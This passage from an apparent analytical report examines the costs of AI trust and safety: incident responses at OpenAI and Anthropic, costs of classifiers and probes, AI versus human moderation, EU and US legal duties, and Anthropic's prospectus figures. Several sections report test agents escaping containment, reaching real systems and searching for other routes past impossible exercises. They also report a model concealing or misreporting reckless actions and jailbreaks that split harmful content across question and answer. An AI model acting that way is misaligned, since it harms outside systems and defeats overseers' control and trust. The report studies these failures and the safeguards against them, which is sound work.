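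The May messages are easier to understand in hindsight, but stopping the tests in June would probably have cost much less than the response in July. OpenAI saved money by not reading the records promptly, and then had to read millions of old ones after the damage. It estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

### Pauses and reassigned staff at Anthropic

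OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Internet access had been left open by mistake in an outside partner's test environment. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

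Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal tests. It also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. During the pauses, staff moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and built a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. Most of the training had resumed by August 31, but some was still waiting for people to review the tasks.

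Anthropic also asked outside testers to monitor their tests continuously and to check beforehand that a model cannot escape the test environment. The testers will have to do much of this work, although Anthropic follows the same rules for its own tests.

Questions from politicians added to the work. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic on August 10 and was not satisfied with the reply. In a follow-up letter, he used OpenAI's report to press Anthropic on whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in its own tests before July 23.

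Anthropic diverted a larger group of staff before any of this happened. In early April, it began a campaign to strengthen its security and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. Anthropic described the move in its August 31 post about the incidents, but it was not a response to them.

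If the 150 engineers stayed for two months on average, the campaign took 25 person-years of their labour. At a hypothetical $300,000 per engineer per year, that is $7.5 million, not counting the researchers or the delayed products. The campaign did not prevent the July incidents because, as Anthropic concedes, it had missed some tests, especially those that outside partners ran.

### Customer use, capability and faulty tests

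All of these incidents, including Anthropic's, began in tests rather than with customers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in happened during internal tests with reduced safeguards. The UK institute ran one exercise only 122 times across several models, according to ai.rud.is, and in ten of those runs an agent acted against real targets on the internet. Ten times as much activity by customers' agents that week would not have affected the result.

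Faults in the tests explain part of what happened. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises in its set were ones that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the exercises may have been impossible, and the agents kept looking for other ways to succeed.

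Companies keep making new tests, so the cost of repairing faulty ones may not fall with practice, even though a repaired test can be used many times. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its staff could check them, so in April it froze changes for about a month. Software flagged over 10% of the tasks in its main training mix as defective, but people had to judge the flags and sometimes dismissed correct ones.

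Capability matters too, since a weaker model given an impossible exercise would just have failed. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In the UK tests, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but these counts can't be compared fairly because the summary does not give the number of runs for each model.

Better alignment doesn't necessarily reduce the need for monitoring. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Staff trusted it with harder tasks and supervised it less, so its rare failures could do more harm.

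The amount of work that agents do also has some effect. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. Anthropic gave the growth of its own agents' work as one reason for the April security campaign, alongside Mythos's capability and the pace at which the company was adding computers. Such internal use can grow quickly even if sales do not.

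The cost of responding to an incident also grows more slowly than the amount of activity involved. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for the outside workers who rate Claude's answers. These workers had about 133 million exchanges with Claude. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 transcripts, not counting deliberate tests, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse. At 20 minutes each, a person could read those in about 21 hours. Twice as many exchanges would have required roughly twice as much searching and reading, but no more work to find and correct the faulty setting.

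Customers' agents could still become a larger source of incidents. In OpenAI's early experiments, a model's tendency to attack computer systems during the hacking tests fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Running a hundred times as many comparable tasks would cancel out that improvement. Most customers' tasks are nothing like a hacking test, so the real risk per task is presumably far lower.

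Even very rare behaviour can create a steady workload when AI agents are used at large scale. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had been dishonest about reckless actions, or had tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two of every million completions (single outputs from the model). If customers' agents did this at a rate of two per million, a billion completions would contain 2,000 cases. Anthropic's researchers would need 40 weeks to read them at 50 a week.

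## How far automation has cut the cost of detection and review

In January 2026 Anthropic described a safety filter that needed 3.5% as much computing as the kind it introduced a year earlier. This is probably the strongest published evidence that part of trust and safety is becoming cheaper. The filter blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons without waiting for a human reviewer.

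### Two generations of Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first generation of the system. It is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Staff write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is allowed and what is forbidden. For example, it allows explaining high-school chemistry but forbids acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model turns the list into many artificial examples, which Anthropic uses to train two classifiers. One checks what the user writes. The other checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off midway.

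The published cost figures for this system come from a later version than the one in its best-known test. In that test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000, and participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly every forbidden question, but the prototype refused far more requests than later versions. A more practical version refused over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of real requests refused. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, presumably in this later version, since nobody had found one in the prototype.

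A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers could beat the pair of classifiers by making the question and the answer each look harmless on its own. The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both together. This was safer but cost 50% more, so they looked for ways to make it cheaper. The table shows each stage.

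| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe first, larger classifier second | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% in cost if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. That fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

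On live traffic, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old pair to 0.05% for the final system. Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop starts instead from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The final system also refuses more than the two intermediate ones, so the last reduction in computing may have made it somewhat worse for users. The 0.05% includes every request that the classifier would have blocked in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, not only false positives, and the paper gives no count of how many were harmless.

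The safety gain is also uncertain. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the old pair's rate, they would have found three or four. If the final system were no safer than the old pair, a result this good would still occur by chance about 12% of the time.

### Where the saving came from

Most messages are obviously harmless, so it is wasteful to give each of them an expensive check. In a staged system, a cheap first check looks at everything and passes only doubtful messages to a costlier one. If the first check costs *a* per message, the second costs *b*, and a share *p* of messages goes on to the second, the average cost is

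*a* + *p* × *b*

The first check can afford to be oversensitive, because a false alarm leads to a second look instead of a refusal.

In Anthropic's first staged system, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the larger one costs 1 unit, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43. More than three-quarters of that comes from the first check, so the obvious next step was to make that check cheaper.

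Anthropic reduced the cost of detection with a probe. While a language model writes an answer, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A probe is a simple formula that combines these numbers into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model has to compute the numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the first check adds almost no computation and sends 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, the average cost falls from 0.43 to about 0.055. This eightfold reduction matches the one they measured.

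The cost fell about 43-fold from the most expensive system in the table to the cheapest. A newer classifier model and better engineering cut it by a factor of 3, the small first classifier by about 1.8, and the probe by about 8. None of these savings obviously depended on how many conversations Anthropic had already screened. A laboratory with few customers could have invented the probe, so the fall in cost is poor evidence for a learning curve.

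Traffic growth could also use up the saving. The final system is about 29 times cheaper per message than the old pair. If traffic grew as fast as Anthropic's revenue recently has, about 14-fold in a year, the total bill would return to its old level in around 15 months, though revenue is only a rough guide to traffic, as the enforcement figures showed. A wave of abuse would also raise the bill, because doubling the share of suspicious messages nearly doubles the average cost.

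In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. One combination of a probe and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer errors, weighted by seriousness. The margins of error were wide, but Google still deployed probes in its products.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives a much less encouraging figure, reporting that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some of the company's launches. OpenAI also screens content in stages. Small classifiers pick out content on sensitive subjects such as biology and self-harm, and a model called Safety Reasoner then checks that content against the written policy.

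OpenAI's 16% and Anthropic's 1% measure different things, because Anthropic's classifiers cover one category of harm, whereas OpenAI's Safety Reasoner covers several and also checks images and video. OpenAI's figure is also a peak. The company often begins a launch with strict policies and a lot of computing, then adjusts as it learns the real risks. Still, a company that launches new products every few months may spend much of its time near the peak.

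### A billion messages

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false flags when harmful messages are rare. Suppose a service handles 1 billion messages a month, of which 10,000 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful messages finds 9,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless messages, it adds about 1 million false flags, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

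At 10 minutes per flag and 140 working hours a month, reading all of these flagged messages would take about 1,200 people. If a second classifier rereads them and keeps 90% of the harmful ones, the remaining workload depends on how many false flags it also keeps.

| | Flags left for people | Harmful messages among them | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1,009,000 | 9,000 | 1,201 |
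| Second check keeps 10% of false flags | 108,100 | 8,100 | 129 |
| Second check keeps 1% of false flags | 18,100 | 8,100 | 22 |

The better second check cuts the staff by 98%. It also discards 900 harmful messages that the first check had found, bringing the number missed to 1,900 out of 10,000.

It is hard for a second classifier to keep only 1% of the first's false flags, because the first has already misclassified those messages and two classifiers trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, which helps to explain why combining a probe with a classifier works well.

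If traffic doubles and the error rates stay the same, the team grows from 22 to 43. To avoid hiring, the company would have to improve the second check more than tenfold, so that it kept fewer than 0.1% of false flags. Halving the error rate would not be enough, because the number of truly harmful messages to read also doubles. At about 2.2 times the original traffic, harmful messages alone fill the team's working day, and beyond that the company would have to hire more people even if the classifier made no false flags.

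Where the law allows it, a company can avoid the cost of human review by letting software make the final decision, as Anthropic's weapons filter does. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a billion requests would produce 500,000 refusals, and reviewing each one for 10 minutes would take almost 600 people. Anthropic saves that expense, but the filter refuses some legitimate questions. If only 1 request in 100,000 were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes.

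### Models compared with human moderators

Direct comparisons of people and models mostly come from social media. Zefr, an American brand-safety company, keeps advertisements away from videos that the advertiser would dislike. Its study *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The reviewers and models judged up to a minute of each video, deciding whether it showed drugs, alcohol or tobacco, whether it showed death, injury or military conflict, or whether it was children's content.

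The table gives results for three of the models. Its costs per video and error rates are calculated from the published totals, precision (the share of flags that were correct), and recall (the share of risky videos found).

| Reviewer | Cost per video | Risky videos missed | Safe videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 cents | 15% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.8 cents | 5% | 17% |
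| GPT-4o | 28 cents | 17% | 7% |
| Professional reviewers | 65 cents | 3% | 2% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite cost about one thirty-fifth as much as a human reviewer and missed only slightly more unsafe videos, but it wrongly flagged far more safe ones. Its F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was 0.91, compared with 0.98 for the human reviewers. GPT-4o cost about 17 times as much as its smaller version and performed no better.

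The test may overstate the human reviewers' accuracy, because the labels used to mark the models came from the same review process, in which a senior colleague checked a sample of the reviewers' decisions. Models on sale in late 2026 are also much more capable than those tested and would presumably make fewer mistakes. Some of the tested models' mistakes were rather basic. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama mistook a video about a lawn-care company, titled "grass dealer", for drug content, and all six models did the same with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction. The models generally did worse in languages other than English.

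More importantly for cost, 55% of the sample was risky. Suppose a service has 100,000 videos, of which only 1% are risky, and Flash-Lite makes errors at the same rates. It would flag about 950 risky videos and 17,100 safe ones, so the share of correct flags would fall from 87% to about 5%. (Ordinary videos may be easier to clear than Zefr's safe examples, which would reduce the number of false flags.)

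Screening those 100,000 videos with Flash-Lite and sending every flagged video to a person would cost about $13,600, which is 79% less than the $65,000 cost of having people watch everything. Human review would account for 86% of that $13,600, so even a free model would reduce the total by only 14%.

Sending fewer cases to people would save more, provided that the software can identify its likely mistakes. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), also partly by Zefr researchers, describes a second system trained to predict a moderation model's mistakes from signs such as how evenly the model divided its probability between possible answers. The system sent 16–26% of text items and 5–27% of videos to a person, depending on the model. The test sets contained a fixed number of mistakes, so these percentages may not hold for live traffic.

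The reported savings are overstated because the paper's cost formula counts the same benefit twice. With GPT-4o-mini, the system sent 148 of roughly 900 text items to a person, and the paper reports a cost of $38, compared with $127 for trusting the model every time. The formula adds a cost for every error the system lets through and also subtracts the value of every error it catches. Counting the benefit once brings the cost to roughly $120. By this measure, the system was much better than simpler ways of choosing cases for review, but hardly cheaper than having no human review.

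Human review saved so little because mistakes were cheap. Bachar and colleagues estimated that an error cost about 85 cents in lost customers, while a review cost more than half that. Missing a threat of violence does far more harm, so it makes sense to have a person read a case even when the model is very probably right. A cheaper or better model would therefore replace less of the human work in reviewing such threats.

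### Fewer cases, but harder ones

One view is that automation lets a platform grow without hiring more reviewers. Another is that software handles the easy cases and leaves people with the slow ones. *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026), a report by the consultancy PwC, combines both views. It forecasts that front-line moderation will level off and then decline even as platforms grow, while complex cases, appeals and the oversight of AI systems will increase.

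PwC supports the first forecast with an analysis of the European Union's database of moderation decisions, in which software made 97% of detections on major platforms and more than half of the decisions to remove content. It also warns that AI at scale isn't necessarily cheaper than human reviewers, but its examples are Microsoft's and Uber's spending on AI tools for their own staff, which is weak evidence about moderation. PwC advises companies on handling complexity, so it also has a reason to predict more of it.

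In an online trial of a staged system for video moderation, *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) reports that the first stage removed 97.5% of traffic before it reached the expensive model. The full system was also more precise than before. But moderation actions rose by 41% because of the change in detection, not a change in what people uploaded. If the same share of affected users appealed as before, appeals staff would have 41% more work.

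In Google's cyberattack tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged only 0.3% of ordinary prompts, but 14% of innocent questions about cybersecurity, such as how a famous breach happened. False flags therefore come disproportionately from people with a legitimate interest in a dangerous subject, and a reviewer can't dismiss those flags at a glance. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of the research, describes an approach in which software decides the easy cases and, for the hard ones, writes out reasons to help a human expert decide.

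Automation can cut the number of cases people review by much more than it cuts their hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers handle 10,000 cases a month. Of these, 9,000 are easy and take 5 minutes each, and 1,000 are hard and take 45 minutes each, so each group takes 750 hours. If software handles all the easy cases, people review 90% fewer cases but work only 50% fewer hours, and their average time per case rises from 9 minutes to 45. If traffic then doubles, the hard cases take 1,500 hours, the same total as before automation.

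In this example, automation reduces the number of staff once, and staffing then grows with volume again from that lower level. Staffing would stay flat only if software kept taking over harder cases as fast as traffic grew. That could happen for a while, since models are improving quickly. But it seems not to have happened everywhere, since Anthropic's appeals rose more than elevenfold in a year alongside its bans.

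### Costs outside the tests

None of these studies includes the cost of appeals, so their tests can rank a cheap classifier with many false positives above a more expensive one that would cost the company less overall.

A fixed test set also can't include abuse that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic's first classifiers needed replacing within about a year, and the first fix made screening 50% more expensive before later work made it cheaper. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the intermediate system, which used two classifiers, during the public attack programme, but expert attackers working outside the programme then found some.

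Ordinary changes in how people use a product can also cause detectors to miss attacks. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones, such as a request placed among several code repositories. A more sophisticated probe still missed 88%. Training on long prompts reduced the miss rate to about 1%, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers also found designs that handled long prompts fairly well after training only on short ones, so a company that can afford good researchers may avoid the cost of training on long prompts.

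When a company changes a policy, it has to retrain its traditional classifier, which learns the rules only from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI built Safety Reasoner partly to avoid this. The model takes the current policy as input for each decision, which saves labelling and retraining but uses more computing per case. Dedicated classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, so a company may pay for both on difficult subjects.

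Some of this upkeep doesn't depend on traffic. The 1,736 hours of attacks on Anthropic's final system equal about a year's work for one person, however many users Claude has. The prizes, which had risen to a maximum of $35,000, are also small for a company of Anthropic's size. Cunningham and colleagues say that regular attacks by people remain essential, because a team that relies on artificial tests can end up with a classifier that does well only on those tests. They also found that faults in the surrounding software could let attackers through even when the classifier worked. Anthropic presumably also has to train and test a new probe whenever it releases a new version of Claude, because each probe depends on the internal numbers of one particular model.

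## Legal duties that recur with use

Software can close an account and send the user an explanation without anyone reading the case. But if the user complains, European law requires some online services to involve qualified staff in the decision. Better classifiers can reduce this work but can't replace the staff entirely.

The cost of a legal duty changes with use in a way that depends on what triggers the duty. The table lists the main duties under US law and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

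| Duty | Trigger | Can software do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Report child sexual exploitation (US) | The company learns of an apparent case | Yes |
| Answer notices of illegal content (EU) | Someone sends a notice | Yes, if the company discloses this |
| Give reasons for a restriction (EU) | The company removes content or closes an account | Yes |
| Decide complaints (EU platforms) | A user, or someone who sent a notice, complains | No |
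| Assess systemic risks (largest EU services) | Every year, and before some launches | Probably not |
| Undergo an independent audit (largest EU services) | Every year | No |

### Duties that arise case by case

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires an online company to report apparent child sexual exploitation to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. Reporting offences that seem planned or imminent is optional.

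The law does not require a company to search for such material, so the number of compulsory reports depends on how hard the company looks as well as on how many people use its product. A company that scans nothing will rarely learn of a case and will have little to report.

The company can also decide most of what it includes in a report. It can probably meet its legal duty with a report that has too little detail for the police to use, which may partly explain why NCMEC receives so many reports without enough information to locate the offence.

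Section 2258A does not require a person to look at an image before the company reports it, but skipping that step can create work for the police. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that investigators needed a warrant to open images that Google had reported automatically, because no Google employee had viewed them.

Congress has raised the cost of each report. Since 2024 companies have had to preserve the reported material for a year, up from 90 days, so a company that files reports at a steady rate must keep about four times as much in storage. The maximum fine for a first knowing and wilful failure to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for companies with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. If a report takes ten minutes and staff time costs $100 an hour, $850,000 would pay for 51,000 reports, so a company in doubt has good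 reason to file.

The DSA, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, adds further duties for each case. Article 16 requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to let anyone notify them of illegal content. The service must acknowledge each notice, decide what to do and tell the sender. Under Article 17, it must also tell users why it removed their content or closed their account for breaking the law or its terms.

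Software can do most of this with templates. The duty to give reasons also does not apply to high-volume, deceptive commercial content, so a company that closes 100,000 spam accounts does not have to give each spammer a reason.

Complaints are harder to automate because Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on them, and bars platforms from leaving those decisions to software alone. Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to challenge a decision free of charge. Online platforms are hosting services that spread users' content to the public, and small companies are mostly exempt. People whose notices led to no action can also complain, so a platform cannot avoid complaints by banning fewer users.

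Suppose a platform closes 1 million European accounts in a year and 3.5% of their owners complain, which is roughly Anthropic's recent rate of appeals. Handling the 35,000 complaints at ten minutes each would occupy about three and a half people for the year. If software drafted every decision and a qualified employee spent one minute checking each draft, the work would take about a third of one person's time, but it would still grow in proportion to the number of complaints.

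This minimum depends on what counts as supervision. An employee who approves 500 decisions with one click is arguably not supervising them, but Article 20(6) does not specify how long staff must spend on each case.

It is also doubtful that the rule applies to ChatGPT, because the Commission classifies it as a search engine and Article 20 covers only online platforms. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of the two, partly because users can build custom versions of it (custom GPTs) for others to use. If regulators accepted this, the law might require staff to supervise the handling of complaints about custom GPTs. OpenAI already has people review appeals against account closures, but it may not be legally required to.

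Search engines do face a smaller staffing requirement under Article 12, which requires a contact point that lets users choose a means of communication that is not solely automated. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* names an AI chat interface as the contact point for European users and also gives a telephone number. OpenAI presumably needs staff to answer at least some of those calls.

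### ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a status for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT search over the six months to March, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

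OpenAI must assess the risk that its service spreads illegal content, and the risks it poses to minors, users' mental and physical well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must then take reasonable measures to reduce these risks. It must also undergo a yearly outside audit, give regulators and approved researchers access to data, and keep a public archive of its advertisements. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* adds that OpenAI must set up a compliance team independent of the rest of its operations.

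This is a stepped cost, but a forecast based only on user numbers would have put the step too early. ChatGPT search averaged 120.4 million European users in the six months to September 2025, and the new duties begin 15 months after that period ended. Slaughter and May, a law firm, attributes some of the uncertainty during those months to a debate over whether an AI assistant could count as a search engine.

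Once the duties apply, additional users have little direct effect on the cost of the audit. Suppose the audit, compliance team and yearly risk assessment together cost a hypothetical €10 million. A service with 45 million users would pay about 22 cents per user. With 185.6 million users, OpenAI's count for the six months to September 2026, it would pay about 5 cents per user, or 76% less.

New products may have more effect than growth in users. OpenAI must repeat the risk assessment before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Slaughter and May expects this to matter particularly for AI companies, because their products change quickly and they have little guidance to follow. Six such launches in a year could require six extra assessments, even if the number of users stayed the same.

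The measures to reduce risk could cost far more than the assessments. The DSA lists adjusting the resources for content moderation as one option, but it does not prescribe a number of moderators. The Commission could press OpenAI to hire more moderators, and OpenAI could reply that better software would be just as effective.

Fines give the Commission some leverage in such an argument. They can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue, so the maximum rises as a company sells more. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million, about two years after designating it, for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. The fine would have paid 2,000 employees for a year at €100,000 each.

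### The supervisory fee

Companies with designated services also pay fees to cover the cost of their own supervision. This cost was €42.56 million in 2025, including the work of about 138 full-time staff, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). An equal split among the 24 services on the list at the end of that year would be about €1.8 million each.

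Foo reports in *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* that a company's EU fee depends on its number of users and on whether it made a profit the year before. Meta and TikTok sued after the Commission charged them 0.05% of their worldwide net income, which is the legal maximum. A company with a profit of €1 billion therefore pays at most €500,000, and a company with a loss pays nothing, however many people use its service.

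The method of calculating the fee is also in dispute. In September 2025 the General Court ruled against the Commission in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and a parallel Meta case because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal instrument. The court gave it 12 months to correct this. MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reported in January that the Commission had appealed. Whatever the outcome, the cap keeps the fee small compared with the cost of a large moderation team.

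### Search and conversation

The figure of 159.1 million includes only people who used ChatGPT to search. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of a local election. The stricter rules should cover a request for the candidates' names, but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for, although that is a likely place for misinformation.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are less sure that the chat function is exempt from these duties. The designation does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, and OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include chat. But they also point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service.

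The difference greatly affects trust-and-safety costs. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, so a narrow reading would exclude more than half of them. It would probably exclude an even larger share of the expensive cases, since people who confide violent plans or write romance scams have little need for web search.

Classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have subjected OpenAI to the complaint duties, but Stan thinks OpenAI might have welcomed the label. Platform law generally shields companies from liability for what their users post, and applying it to a chatbot would have implied that the model's answers are someone else's content. For a company facing lawsuits over those answers, that protection could be worth more than the wages of a complaints team.

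### Referring threats to the police

Section 2258A covers the sexual exploitation of children but not threats of violence in general. When OpenAI's staff debated the Tumbler Ridge account in 2025, they applied the company's own test, and apparently no Canadian law required them to call the police.

The EU does have such a duty. Article 18 of the DSA requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information "giving rise to a suspicion" of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including a crime that is only likely to happen. This threshold looks lower than OpenAI's old test of an imminent and credible risk. Some employees feared real violence from the Tumbler Ridge user. Had she been in the EU, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it had no suspicion.

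Article 18 of the DSA applies to ChatGPT only if it is a hosting service, and the DSA doesn't make clear whether search engines count as hosting services. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT qualifies because it stores users' prompts. OpenAI offers a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which binds only hosting services, so it seems to accept that at least part of the product is one.

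A similar duty elsewhere would not necessarily raise a company's costs. Suppose 1,000 doubtful cases arise each month, and each takes five hours to investigate and half an hour to report to the police. Investigating them all would require about 36 people. If the law punished a missed report but not a needless one, a staff of four could report all 1,000 without investigating them. The police would then have to investigate, and they might visit many innocent users.

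Geist's alternative, openness about how companies decide on referrals, would cost them much less per case. Once a company has written its criteria and set up a way to count its decisions, publishing the criteria and counts takes about the same work for 200 referrals as for 2,000. But openness would not require a company to investigate anyone, so a company that cared only about cost could publish a very strict test for referrals and keep its team small.

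### A minimum per case or a bill that grows

Most of these duties set a minimum for handling each case but leave the company some influence over the number of cases. It will have fewer reports to make to NCMEC if it scans less, and fewer decisions to explain if it closes fewer accounts. It has less control over notices and complaints, because other people decide whether to send them. Complaint handling is therefore the clearest example of a legal cost that grows with use, at least for services that count as platforms.

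Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires audits of the developer, so the number of audits does not grow with the number of customers. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on audits and $2 million on complaints, and then its traffic and accumulated experience both grow tenfold. The audits might still cost $2 million. The complaints would cost $20 million if the cost per complaint stayed the same, or about $9.5 million if it fell 20% with each doubling of experience. A rule like Article 20(6) would limit that saving because a qualified person must still spend some time on every complaint.

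## What company accounts reveal about spending

A company's accounts include reviewers' wages, auditors' fees and the cost of computing for classifiers. Anthropic made its accounts public on October 26, 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares on Nasdaq. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave results for the first half of the year, and an amendment on November 2 added the third quarter.

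The table combines half-year figures from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) with third-quarter figures from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and the investment research site Sacra's profile *Anthropic* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars. The row for other operating expenses is the total minus computing.

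| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 16.96 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 9.86 |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% | 58% |
| Other operating expenses | 0.97 | 8.03 | 7.66 |
| Operating loss | 2.14 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years, while computing expense grew almost fourfold and all other expenses about eightfold. Safety spending could have grown tenfold and still shrunk as a share of revenue.

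### Looking for the safeguards budget

Press reports on Anthropic's IPO prospectus mention a line for computing and infrastructure and another for "sales, marketing, and partnerships" (Business Standard, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026), but none for safeguards. The cost of safeguards is probably spread across other lines, with classifiers under computing, and engineers, reviewers and lawyers under various staff expenses.

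Safety research has no published total either. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic did not disclose this spending in its confidential draft prospectus and described the returns on it as unclear. It also cites a company blog post about a sample week in July, when safety received 6% of the computing used for AI research and development, and 12% of the computing used for the part of that work driven by AI systems. These figures cover research, so they presumably exclude the screening of customers' messages.

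A rough calculation shows how large the operating cost might be. If half of the $8.95 billion in computing went on serving customers, and safety filters took 5% of that half, the filters would have cost about $224 million in six months. A staff of 500 at $300,000 each per year would add $75 million, bringing the total to about 1.8% of revenue. If the filters took 16%, the peak that OpenAI reported for safety reasoning at some launches, they alone would have cost $716 million. These shares are guesses, but they suggest that uncertainty about computing matters more than uncertainty about the number of reviewers.

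Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its headcount had grown by about 170% in a year, while revenue over the preceding twelve months had grown by about 1,200%.

Appeals against bans rose more than elevenfold over roughly the same period. If the safeguards team grew only as fast as the rest of the company, each member had about four times as many appeals to handle. Anthropic may have used software to draft decisions, spent less staff time on each appeal, hired contractors (who would not count as employees), or expanded this team faster than others. The published accounts are consistent with all of these explanations, which have very different implications for the quality of the decisions.

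### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

In its prospectus, Anthropic estimates that customers it later found violating its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Its revenue for that period was $33.24 billion, so these customers paid between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reached the same range, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026).

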